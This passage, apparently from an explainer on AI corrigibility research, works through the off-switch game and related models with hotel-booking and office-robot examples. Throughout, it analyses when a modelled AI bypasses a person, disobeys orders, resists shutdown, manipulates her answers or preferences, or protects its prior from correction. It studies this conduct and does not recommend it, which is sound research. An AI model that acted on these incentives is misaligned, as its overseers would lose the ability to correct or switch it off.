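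If the range runs from 0 to 100, L is zero and so is the incentive. Asking and booking are both worth 50, so Rob has no reason to prefer either. The theorem still holds, since asking isn't worse, but nothing in the game now discourages Rob from disabling the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly work with normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. For a rational person and a belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive is

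Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. With a mean of 1, the incentive is about 0.40 at a standard deviation of 2, about 0.08 at 1, and about 0.004 at 0.5. So a robot that becomes four times as certain has about a hundredth of its original incentive. The incentive also shrinks as the mean moves away from zero. If the standard deviation stays at 2 but the mean rises from 1 to 3, it falls from 0.40 to about 0.06. A mean of −1 gives the same incentive as a mean of 1, except that the alternative to asking is now for the robot to switch itself off.

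Other factors can easily outweigh an incentive this small. Suppose Rob is certain the hotel is worth exactly 10 to Alice, and she presses the wrong button one time in twenty. Asking is worth 9.5 and booking without asking is worth 10, so Rob books. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, for a robot certain of U_a, deferring is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational, and even then it only ties with the best alternative.

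### When the person can err

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong with the driving. For most people, the balance between the machine's uncertainty and the person's judgment is less obvious, and the second theorem describes it.

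Let π(U_a) be the probability that the person allows an action whose utility to her is U_a. If she is rational, π jumps from 0 to 1 at the point where U_a becomes zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a "noisily rational" person, who errs mostly when little is at stake:

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β))

The parameter β measures how error-prone Alice is. With a β of 10, she would accept a hotel worth 30 to her about 95% of the time, but one worth 5 only about 62% of the time. As β approaches zero she becomes rational, and as it grows large her decision becomes a coin toss.

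If the robot's belief about U_a is normal with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

- σ² is the variance of the robot's belief, so it measures how uncertain the robot is.
- E[π′(U_a)] is the person's average responsiveness. It measures how much the probability that she allows the action rises with each extra unit of utility, averaged over the values the robot considers possible.
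- |μ| is the size of the mean. It measures how strongly the robot's best guess favours acting over switching itself off, or the reverse.
- Pr(C) is the probability of a correction, in which the person overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, she corrects the robot by switching it off, and if μ is negative, by telling it to go ahead.

The value of asking is the average of U_a × π(U_a). The formula follows because, when U_a is normally distributed, this average equals μE[π(U_a)] + σ²E[π′(U_a)]. If μ is positive, the robot would otherwise act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′(U_a)] − μ(1 − E[π(U_a)]), where 1 − E[π(U_a)] is the probability that she switches the robot off.

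The second product, |μ| × Pr(C), is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. The first is what it gains because corrections are related to what the person wants. If she were more likely to press the switch when the action was better, her responsiveness would be negative, and deferring would not be worthwhile however uncertain the robot was.

In this example, a robot's belief about an action's utility has a mean of 1. One person judges that utility without error, while another misjudges it by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The figures are rounded to three decimal places.

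| Robot's standard deviation | Person | Variance × responsiveness | Size of mean × probability of correction | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never errs | 0.704 | 0.309 | 0.396 |
| 2 | Errs | 0.530 | 0.362 | 0.168 |
| 0.5 | Never errs | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | Errs | 0.043 | 0.314 | −0.271 |

Both robots defer to the person who never errs, but only the less certain robot defers to the person who sometimes errs, even though her judgement is equally poor with either robot. The more certain robot expects her to overrule it nearly a third of the time, mostly by mistake, so it acts without asking.

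*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any belief and any pattern of human error, not just normal beliefs and smooth error patterns. It shows that asking is worth G times the probability that the person allows a good action, minus L times the probability that she allows a bad one. If Alice decides wrongly 10% of the time in Russell's example, where G is 18 and L is 8, asking is worth 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 8 = 15.4. This is still well above the 10 that Rob would get by booking.

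Their formula also shows that some mistakes matter more than others. If Alice turns down half the hotels she would have liked but never accepts a bad one, asking is worth only 9, so Rob books without consulting her. If she accepts half the bad ones but never turns down a good one, asking is worth 14, and Rob still asks. Rob was inclined to book anyway, so a mistaken yes leaves Alice no worse off than if Rob hadn't asked. A robot inclined to act therefore has more reason to bypass people who say no too often than people who say yes too often.

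Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage at which the robot learns. The person first reports some of her preferences, for example which of two risottos she likes better, and the robot estimates her utility function from these reports before it decides whether to ask. What matters is the uncertainty that remains after it has learned. They reach four conclusions:

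| | Robot is certain of her utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Asking is no worse than the alternatives | Asking is best |
| Person errs | Asking is never best | Depends on how uncertain the robot is and how much she errs |

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, a robot received 30 noisy comparisons and then had to choose. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred to her. Robots that kept an approximate probability distribution sometimes did, and it made little difference which of three approximations they used. The researchers conclude that engineers should not build AI systems on models that don't represent uncertainty. But the best-estimate robot is certain by construction, so the simulation mainly illustrates the proof. It doesn't show that a neural network with error bars would defer to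 anyone, because the network would also have to choose its actions by this kind of calculation.

### What needless uncertainty costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. They imagined a designer whose robots will serve customers she has never met. She knows from market research how their preferences vary, and each customer gives their robot a noisy indication of what they want. A cautious designer could program the robot to treat that indication as less reliable than it is. This would make the robot more uncertain and so more willing to defer, but also less useful.

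The loss arises because a robot that asks for permission still has to decide what to propose. Suppose Rob can propose one of two hotels. Alice would gain 30 from one and lose 20 from the other, and she has dropped a hint that points to the right one 80% of the time. If Rob trusts the hint, it proposes the right hotel with probability 0.8. Alice accepts that one and refuses the other, so asking is worth 24, compared with 20 for booking the hinted hotel outright. If Rob's designer has made it ignore the hint, it has to pick at random, and by its own estimate asking is worth 15 and booking 5. Ignoring the hint therefore raises Rob's incentive to defer from 4 to 10 but lowers Alice's expected gain from 24 to 15.

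If there were ten hotels and Alice would like only one, a Rob that trusted an equally reliable hint would still produce 24, while one that ignored it would produce 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in their own model, where extra deference reduced value more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from. This is awkward for the proposal, because the systems people most want to be able to switch off will have many options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

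Asking takes the person's attention, but the game assumes that this does not reduce her utility. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The robot would probably never do anything unwanted, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. If each question lowers Alice's utility by 1, Rob should ask about the hotel in Russell's example, where asking gains 8, but not about the one in Neth's, where it gains 0.5. Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking reduces the person's utility at all, a robot that is certain of her utility will always bypass her, even if she never errs, because asking is then worse than the best alternative instead of equal to it. They conclude that a person who values the off switch should not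 treat the messages she sends to the robot as reducing her utility.

One contributor to the post would rather have a robot that asks only when it is uncertain, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated. That seems clearly right for mugs and cushions. It is less obvious for rare disasters, but the same calculation can account for them. If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing Alice a loss of 10,000 and is otherwise mildly good for her, L is 10, and the robot's reason to ask could be as great as in Russell's example. But this works only if the robot gives the disaster some probability. A robot that gave it none would go ahead without asking, even if it calculated correctly from its beliefs.

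### What the theorem does and does not claim

The theorem shows that a robot gains nothing by disabling its off switch if it already aims at a person's utility and the other premises hold. It doesn't establish how to give a robot that aim or that training would produce such a robot. Deference also protects only the person at the switch. A system could defer perfectly to the landlord and still send forged eviction notices, because he would approve them.

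The theorem requires only that Rob is uncertain about U_a, the value of the action, and that Alice knows that value, so the uncertainty need not be about her objectives. Rob may be uncertain because it doesn't know Alice's tastes or because it doesn't know something about the hotel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew a person's utility function exactly could choose a course that she knew to be disastrous, if it lacked some fact that she had. If Rob knows Alice's tastes perfectly, but she has heard that builders are drilling outside the hotel all week, Rob has the same reason to ask her. Uncertainty about preferences is especially relevant because a person usually knows more than a machine does about her own preferences, though she may not know more about tomorrow's share prices.

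A robot that is certain of its objective would also let people switch it off if that objective gave shutdown a high enough score, though Soares and colleagues showed what can go wrong with such scores. The theorem therefore does not show that only uncertainty can make a machine accept shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues call uncertainty a "necessary condition" for leaving the switch alone, but they mean within the game, when the person may err.

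The robot's deference depends partly on the game having only one round. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two possible actions, one that lowers the person's utility by 1 each time and one that raises it by 1. The robot proposes the harmful action, and she tells it to shut off. In a one-round game, it would lose nothing by obeying. With 99 rounds left, it does better to drop the harmful action, stay on, and propose the other, so it disregards the instruction. The post restores deference by also letting her answer "wait". If she tells the robot to shut off instead of to wait, it can infer that it has nothing better to offer. This fix assumes she knows what else the robot might propose.

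Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the game as an abstract model, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, of many more complicated situations. They suggest that, at the extreme, its two players could represent the human race and all AI systems. They expect the main insight to carry over, but they leave for later work what happens if disabling the switch carries a penalty, if the person is unsure what the robot plans, or if there is a second person. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have since examined whether AI agents that would each accept correction alone still do so together.

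In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, Rob can learn what Alice wants only from her decision about the switch, which they name as another important limitation. If Rob could also learn from her old hotel reviews, it might do best to disable the switch, read the reviews, and then decide for itself whether to book.

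## Deference when people err, know less or can be influenced

The argument that Rob should ask Alice before booking the hotel assumes that more information never makes his choices worse and that her answer shows what she wants. Neth doubts both. Other researchers have studied cases in which Alice makes mistakes, Rob knows things that she doesn't, or Rob can change what she wants.

### Why free information should never hurt

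The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 the theorem about free information to which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result. In Good's setting, an agent has to choose an action *f*. It can choose now, or first learn which of several findings E is true, where exactly one of them must be. As Neth states the theorem,

Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f)

The right-hand side is the expected utility of the best action now. The left-hand side is the expected utility of the best action after each finding, weighted by the probability of that finding and summed over all findings. The left-hand side can't be smaller, because the action that is best now is still available after every finding, and the agent switches only if another looks better.

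For example, suppose the hotel is equally likely to be worth 30 or −20 to Alice, so booking it now is worth 5 on average. A friend of hers, who is right 70% of the time, offers an opinion. If he says she would like it, booking is worth 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 15. If he says she wouldn't, booking is worth −5, so Rob doesn't book. The two answers are equally likely, so listening to him is worth 7.5. If the friend were right only 55% of the time, Rob would book whatever the friend said, and listening would be worth 5, the same as booking now.

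The theorem applies when the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, as the coffee robot did when it saw the mop. Learning must also leave the available actions and their utilities unchanged.

### Agents that would rather not know

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a decision rule for people who give special weight to the worst possible outcome. On one version, an option's value is its worst outcome plus each possible improvement, with each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Squaring a probability makes it smaller, so possible gains count for less. Booking the hotel at even odds is worth −20 + 0.5² × 50 = −7.5, so a Rob that followed this rule would not book.

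If the friend who is right 70% of the time said yes, booking would be worth −20 + 0.7² × 50 = 4.5, and Rob would book. But before the friend answers, listening to him has a 0.35 probability of leading to 30, a 0.5 probability of leading to 0, and a 0.15 probability of leading to −20. By Buchak's rule, this is worth −20 + 0.85² × 20 + 0.35² × 30, or about −1.9. Not booking is worth 0, so Rob would rather not hear the friend's advice, which might lead it to book a bad hotel.

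Agents with imprecise probabilities can also have reason to avoid information. Such an agent holds only that a probability lies within a range. Suppose that Rob puts the probability that Alice would like the hotel at 0.5, and a stranger offers an opinion. Rob has no idea how good the stranger's judgement is, so it puts the probability that the stranger is right anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Whatever the stranger says, the probability that Alice would like the hotel now also lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If Rob goes by the worst probability in the range, the value of booking falls from 5 to 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 20 = −15, so it won't book. By its earlier estimate, it would have done better not to listen.

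The theorem also fails for an agent that doubts its own updating. When the friend is right only 55% of the time, his opinion can't improve Rob's choice. If there is even a 1% chance that Rob would update on it wrongly and cancel the booking, he is slightly better off not hearing it. Neth thinks such doubts would be reasonable because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and so is approximating it. Any physical system can also malfunction, and an advanced one would probably take this into account.

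One could reply that designers should not build machines that are sensitive to risk or ambiguity. Neth calls this reasonable, but answers that many people are sensitive to both and may want machines that act for them to share their attitude.

A better reply is that this objection is weak in the original game. If Alice never errs, asking her is at least as good as the alternatives, whatever the hotel is worth to her. Rob will therefore ask if it follows any rule that ranks an option higher when it is never worse and sometimes better, as Buchak's rule does. Rob also has no need to update its beliefs, because it just carries out her decision. Aversion to information becomes a problem only if her answers can mislead, or if Rob makes the final choice itself after hearing them.

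### When the answer can mislead

Neth's other objection is that Alice's answers may be unreliable, even when all of Good's conditions hold. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie, deceive herself about what she likes, or have strategic reasons to hide it. In the modified game, she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, regardless of how much the hotel is worth to her.

In the earlier case from −10 to 90, Alice would gain 45 on average with probability 0.9 and lose 5 on average with probability 0.1. Asking is now worth

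0.9 × 45 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 5 × e = 40.5 − 41e

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob should bypass Alice if her error rate *e* is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. In Russell's example, where the range is −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26*e* and booking is worth 10, so the threshold is 8/26, or about 31%. Whenever Rob would otherwise book, the threshold is L/(G + L), where G and L are the expected gains and losses from the last section. With a range of −1 to 99, Rob will bypass Alice if she errs more than about once in 10,000 answers.

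These thresholds assume that Alice is as likely to misjudge a superb hotel as a mediocre one. Suppose she is instead noisily rational, with a β of 3. In the case from −10 to 90, she would give the wrong answer about 4% of the time, more than three times the 1.2% threshold, but mostly when little was at stake. Asking would still be worth about 40.4, and Rob should ask. So if people's errors follow a realistic pattern, deference may be worthwhile at higher error rates than the threshold suggests. This doesn't restore the guarantee, because a sufficiently confident Rob will bypass anyone who ever errs.

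None of this contradicts Good's theorem, which implies that Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice. Deferring to her also removes the option of hearing a no and booking anyway. Suppose that Alice errs 2% of the time and says no. Rob now thinks there is only about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, but she would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8. Before she answers, Rob therefore expects 40 if it can choose for itself after hearing her, since it will book either way, and about 39.7 if it has to do what she says. In the original game, deferring made no difference because Rob would never have wanted to overrule her.

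Neth doubts that it would be practical to program Rob to assume that Alice never misleads it, because a machine with so poor a grasp of human psychology would do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Even if machines rarely failed to defer, a single failure could be catastrophic if its effects were irreversible. Such failures may not be rare, either, because people often make misleading statements about what they want.

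Neth concludes that the project of building provably beneficial AI faces a dilemma. A proof that machines will defer needs assumptions about how they reason and what they can find out. Strong assumptions, such as expected utility maximisation and perfect access to people's preferences, yield interesting theorems that may not apply to real machines, while weaker ones cover more machines but let us prove very little. There might be suitable assumptions in between, but we know too little about future AI to be confident of finding them.

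The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee. It matters less to an engineer who wants to know how much error a design can tolerate, because formulas like L/(G + L) give that amount within the model. But the result depends on G and L, which Rob calculates from its own prior.

### Obeying a mistaken person

If Alice is wrong, Rob may serve her better by disobeying, as with the toddler in the self-driving car. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this in an assistance game where the person gives the robot an order in each round and the robot decides whether to follow it. She may give orders that don't serve her own preferences, and the robot learns about θ from her orders.

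Suppose Alice cares either about quiet or about a central location, and each of her orders has an 80% chance of matching her preference. Rob starts out considering the two equally likely. After her first order, it is 80% confident that the order matches her preference, so it obeys. If she orders a quiet hotel five times and then a central one, the odds that she prefers quiet are 4⁴, or 256 to 1, so Rob treats the sixth order as a mistake and books the quiet hotel. A robot that always obeyed would book the right hotel 80% of the time, while Rob will eventually get it right almost every time.

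Milli and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. The best possible robot never does worse than one that always obeys, and it always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. In the long run, a robot that learns the person's preferences obeys only the orders that serve them. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by judging for itself, but the longer it takes to learn. If Alice ordered the right hotel only 60% of the time, quiet orders would have to outnumber central ones by 14 instead of four before Rob was as confident.

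Rob may be wrong about the sixth order. Perhaps Alice chose the central hotel because her sister lives next door, a factor Rob's model leaves out. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out things the person cared about obeyed her less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore advise designers to include too many features in a robot's model rather than too few.

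They also suggest how a robot could detect that something is missing from its model. The robot always obeys the first ten orders, and for each one it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if it had estimated θ from that order alone. With the right model, it nearly always would, so if it often would not, it should distrust its model and keep obeying. This check works for a robot that plans with the single θ that best explains her orders. Benavoli and colleagues found that robots with a single best estimate never deferred, but in their game the robot had to decide whether to ask. Here she gives the order without being asked, and the robot considers it before acting.

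Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues likewise argue that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe. They add that operators should not always accept a machine's refusal, because machines are sometimes wrong too.

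This is a good argument for letting Rob use its own judgement about hotels, but a weaker one for letting it decide whether to be switched off. If Rob wrongly refuses to book the central hotel, Alice can complain or book it herself, but if it wrongly refuses to switch off, she can no longer correct that mistake or any later ones. In the model, both refusals count only as lost reward.

Neth accepts that a Rob with a reasonable prior may be right to ignore a mistaken Alice. But the off-switch game was supposed to make deference independent of such details. Designers were not supposed to have to write down the correct reward function, but if deference depends on Rob's prior, they have to write down a good prior, which is presumably just as hard. Neth considers Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough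 that people would accept this, and doubts that their answer would be reliable, it will carry out the plan without asking.

### When the machine knows things the person does not

So far Rob has bypassed Alice only because she might be wrong. Garber and colleagues show that a machine may also have reason to bypass a perfectly rational person if each knows something the other doesn't. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files, and her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Her assistant has code that works on only one version. She knows which version she has, the assistant knows which version the code is for, and neither can tell the other. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

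| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running unknown code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 with version 2.0, so she agrees. The code therefore runs only when she has version 2.0 (the bottom row), and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

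The two do better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. When it asks, she now knows that the code is for version 2.0, so she can refuse exactly when it would crash her computer. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, higher than for any other pair of strategies. Although the assistant shares her payoff and she makes no mistakes, it still acts half the time without giving her a chance to stop it.

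Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, as the person does in the original game, that side can safely make all the decisions. But a machine can ask less often when the person knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a person who knows only the first digit of her version number does best with an assistant that always asks, and the payoff is 1. If she knows the full number, the best assistant runs one of two kinds of code without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3. On one version she refuses every request because the other kind of code would crash her computer, so the assistant can secure a small gain there only by acting without asking.

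The assistant in the first example could fix the problem by telling her which code it has. She could then decide every case correctly, for a payoff of 2, and the assistant could always ask her. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a machine that can tell a rational person everything it has observed never needs to bypass her. Conversely, if the person can tell the machine everything she has observed, it never needs to ask her, because it can decide as well as she could.

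Partial communication can make a machine ask a person less often. Garber and colleagues describe a machine that may be in any of three situations, two of them rare. If it can tell the person nothing, it does best to ask every time, which gives an expected payoff of 7.5. If it can send one of two messages, it does best to use them to distinguish the two rare situations, ask her about those, and act alone in the common one. This raises the payoff to 9.75. With three messages, it can report which situation it is in, so it does best to ask every time again, and the payoff rises to 10.25. If each rare situation has a probability of 1%, the machine with two messages asks 2% of the time.

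In all these examples, the machine bypasses the person because doing so raises her own payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what she cares about, such as deciding for herself what runs on her computer. They leave open how often such situations arise in practice. Even so, the results undermine the hope that giving people more information, or machines more ways to explain themselves, will always make machines defer more.

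In these examples, the person has to infer something from the fact that the assistant is asking. People often don't reason this way, so Garber and colleagues also consider someone who ignores what she could learn from being asked. Giving her more information can then lower the payoff, so a machine trying to help her could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

### When an assistance agent shuts down

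Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out conditions under which an agent in an assistance game shuts down. In their model, the agent first takes some action that may influence the person. She then either asks it to shut down or doesn't, and it decides what to do. An agent is "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever she would be better off with it off, judging by the information she has. They prove that an assistance agent has this property if four conditions hold:

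- By the time it decides, it knows what she values.
- Its decision determines whether it shuts down.
- She never asks it to shut down when she would be better off letting it continue.
- It knows everything that she has observed.

The colleague who noticed cleaning fluid in the coffee robot's cup would violate the last condition, because the robot didn't know about the fluid. The theorem therefore leaves out cases in which a person knows of a danger that the machine has missed, which are the cases in which people most need an off switch. The agent also already knows the person's values, so its deference doesn't come from uncertainty about them.

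For an AI, shutting down when it should is also different from shutting down when asked. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user into saying the opposite of what she wants and then does the opposite of what she says. The chatbot stops exactly when she would want it to, but disobeys her every time.

To get from shutdown alignment to obedience, Carey and Everitt need four further conditions. The agent must stay on in at least some cases, and its decision to shut down must reliably bring about shutdown. Shutting down must not leave the person with negative expected utility. Finally, the agent must be uncertain enough about her values that, whenever she asks it to stop or isn't supervising it properly, it treats it as possible that she would be better off if it shut down. Even then, they prove only that the agent obeys the requests she actually makes, not that it would still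 obey if she changed her mind. These conditions are also hard to combine with the other list, which requires the agent to know what she values. Carey and Everitt say that the assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

One of their counterexamples shows why an assistance agent might manipulate someone it is trying to help. A person wants one of three things, and if the agent manipulates her, she may name the wrong one. If the agent correctly models how manipulation distorts her answers, it can still work out what she wants, and it scores slightly more than 2/3. If its model is wrong, it scores −2/3. An agent that doesn't manipulate her and does what she says scores 2/3 whether or not its model is correct, but an agent that is confident enough in its model will manipulate her for the slightly higher score.

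### Changing what people want

A machine may also be able to change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Good's theorem rules this out by assuming that learning does not change utilities, and the assistance game does so by keeping θ fixed. Neth observes that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and that Rob may have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. Russell worries that social media algorithms designed to maximise engagement already have this incentive. Neth points out that a machine can have this incentive even if it lets people switch it off.

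In Russell's hotel example, asking Alice is worth 18. Suppose Rob could first send her a month of flattering articles about luxury hotels, after which she would certainly value this one at 30. If Rob's payoff depends on what she wants when she stays there, the articles raise the value of asking from 18 to 30. Rob doesn't need to disable the off switch, because Alice will gladly give permission when asked.

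Rob's designers could instead make its payoff depend on what Alice wanted before she read the articles. After reading them, she would still say yes, even if her earlier self would have hated the hotel, so asking would be worth only 10. Rob would then have a reason not to send the articles. But it would also have a reason to resist changes of mind that Alice would endorse. Suppose she reads about how luxury hotels treat their staff and decides never to stay in one again. Rob would treat her refusal as an error and have an incentive to keep such articles from her. To tell the two cases apart, it would need a standard for which influences on her are legitimate, and her preferences at one moment don't provide that standard.

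Carey and Everitt propose shutdown instructability, a stricter standard than shutdown alignment. The agent must shut down when asked, ensure that the person asks whenever she would be better off with it off, and be safe to switch off at any time. These requirements prevent it from using threats or deception to avoid shutdown, or from making itself indispensable. But it may still influence her mood, preferences and other instructions if it does enough good to compensate. In their example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating the person into giving it more computing power. She is still better off with the agent on, so she has no reason to switch it off.

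## Deference after the system has learned what it can

A system that works for someone for months has many ways to find out what she wants, unlike Rob in the original off-switch game. The more it learns, the less reason it has to let her overrule it, and once it has learned all it expects to learn about its objective, it has no reason left to defer. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. In an entry of that name on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, he argues that it is an obstacle to every current proposal for making a system defer by making it uncertain about its objective.

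### Why a system that expects to learn resists now

The argument needs six premises:

1. The system maximises the expected value of its objective, but is uncertain which of several candidates that objective is.
2. No single plan does well by all the candidates.
3. What people do is evidence of which candidate is right, and people left to themselves would do fairly well by it.
4. The system can go on collecting this evidence for as long as it stays on.
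5. Once it knows the objective, it can achieve more than people would without it.
6. It can foresee all this, and it is able to stop people from switching it off.

The first three premises are the case for deference. Suppose the office robot thinks its owner needs drawing pins, paperclips or staples, each with a probability of one third. It starts making drawing pins, and she reaches for the switch. The robot concludes that she doesn't need drawing pins, so the probability is now one half for paperclips and one half for staples. Let 1 be the value of the best batch it could have made if it had known from the start what she needed.

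| What the robot does now | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carries on with drawing pins | 0 |
| Makes only paperclips, or only staples | 0.5 |
| Divides its wire equally between the two | 0.5 |
| Switches itself off and leaves the work to her | 0.7 |

The owner is slower than the robot, but she knows which item she needs, so the robot does best to switch itself off. The case for switching off is stronger when there are more candidate items. With ten equally likely items, a guess or an even mixture would be worth only 0.1, and even a very clumsy owner would do better than that. But if a mixture is good enough, for example if making some of each item is worth 0.8, the robot would keep working.

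Under the other three premises, the robot has an option that is missing from the table. It can keep its owner away from the switch, watch which tray she refills, and then make the right item. If the delay reduces the value of the batch to 0.9, this is better than 0.7. The robot therefore resists even while completely undecided between paperclips and staples, because it expects to find out which one she wants.

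Staying on can be the better choice even if the robot isn't confident of learning which item its owner needs. If it learns nothing, it can switch itself off later, when she will have less time left and the result will be worth, for example, 0.6. If *q* is the probability that it learns which item she needs, staying on is worth 0.9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*), which is more than the 0.7 from switching off now whenever *q* is above one third. The robot in the 100-round game of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* ignored a shutdown order for a similar reason, because it could still find a better action in the remaining rounds.

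The fifth and sixth premises restrict the argument to capable systems. A robot that could achieve only 0.6 after learning everything would still do best to switch off, and one that could not reach the switch would have no choice about being switched off.

Designers might try to remove the fourth premise by making the robot believe that it could not learn from any observation which item its owner needs, but this conflicts with the third premise. The robot was willing to switch off only because it thought that its owner would make paperclips if she needed paperclips and staples if she needed staples, and a robot that believes this can learn what she needs by watching her. If she instead did something that suited both possibilities, her behaviour would not show which she needed, but the robot could probably do the same thing better. If the robot's uncertainty had no connection with what people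 do, it would have no reason to defer to them and would act on the average of its candidate objectives.

Arbital suggests another direction for research. People who try to switch a system off usually believe that it will reach the wrong conclusion however much it learns, and ideally the system would believe this too. But a system that understood the attempt as evidence would correct its reasoning to account for it, and would then expect the corrected reasoning to be good. To share the people's belief, it would have to believe that its conclusion will be wrong even after it has allowed for being wrong. Decision theorists know a puzzle with a similar structure, in which Death, who predicts people's choices very well, tells a man in Damascus that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. Nobody has used this similarity to design a system.

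### When resistance does harm

If the robot learns the right objective, its owner gets 0.9 instead of 0.7, so by her own standards it was right to resist being switched off. She may dislike being kept from the switch, but a correct objective would include that dislike, and the robot would have counted it. Yudkowsky accepts this. If designers could write down a prior that reliably led to what people want, they would only have to build a system with it, and could let the system improve itself at any speed. They want an off switch because they do not expect to get the prior right on the first attempt.

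Suppose the owner needs rubber bands, which the robot's designers never included among the possibilities. The robot still calculates a value of 0.9, but whatever it makes after its research is worth nothing to her, and she would have been better off with the 0.7 she could have produced herself.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers point out that it doesn't know the colour, and that they would use plenty of it themselves if it let them switch it off. The AI asks what the colour is. Once they tell it the colour is red, their knowledge no longer gives it a reason to defer to them.

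Whether people should want a robot that resists therefore depends on the probability *r* that its learning will reach the right answer. If a wrong answer is worth 0, resistance is better for them when 0.9*r* is more than 0.7, so *r* must be above about 78%. If a wrong answer is a disaster worth −10, *r* must be above about 98%. The robot cannot do this calculation for them, because it assigns zero probability to all of its candidates being wrong.

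The robot's designers may not be able to correct its prior later. They wrote a rule that turns evidence into an objective, and the robot will judge any change to that rule by the objective it expects to reach under the current rule. It therefore has the same reason to protect the rule as Soares and colleagues' agent had to protect its fixed utility function. A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* described the result as a single level of corrigibility, since people can correct what the system believes about its objective but not how it forms those beliefs.

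A short forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, treats learning the facts about people as the easy step, which even a hostile system would take in order to deceive them. The hard step is specifying the procedure that works out a person's objective from those facts. Any intelligent species would discover the same laws of probability, but an alien species would write a different procedure for finding objectives, because it would want its machines to serve aliens. Greater intelligence therefore helps a system learn the facts but does not correct a badly specified procedure.

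### A prior that leaves out the truth

Under Bayes' rule, a candidate with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence. Suppose the robot gives paperclips and staples a probability of 0.5 each, but its owner needs rubber bands. She throws away a box of paperclips and a box of staples. The robot's model gives this a 1% chance if she needs paperclips and a 0.2% chance if she needs staples. Neither candidate explains her behaviour, but the rule only compares them with each other, so the probability of paperclips rises to 0.83.

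A mistake in the reward function can have the same effect even if the prior is sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. For instance, Rob might order Alice a plain meal, worth 1, or one with peanut sauce, worth 2 if she isn't allergic to peanuts (θ = 0) and −50 if she is (θ = 1).

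There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A Rob with this fault values the sauce at 2 if Alice has no allergy and at 54 if she does, so it orders the sauce whatever she tells it. Rob is faulty and Alice is allergic in 5% of all cases, and these cases alone reduce the average value of the game by 2.5. Even if Alice always gives the best possible orders, the game is worth −1.05 to her on average.

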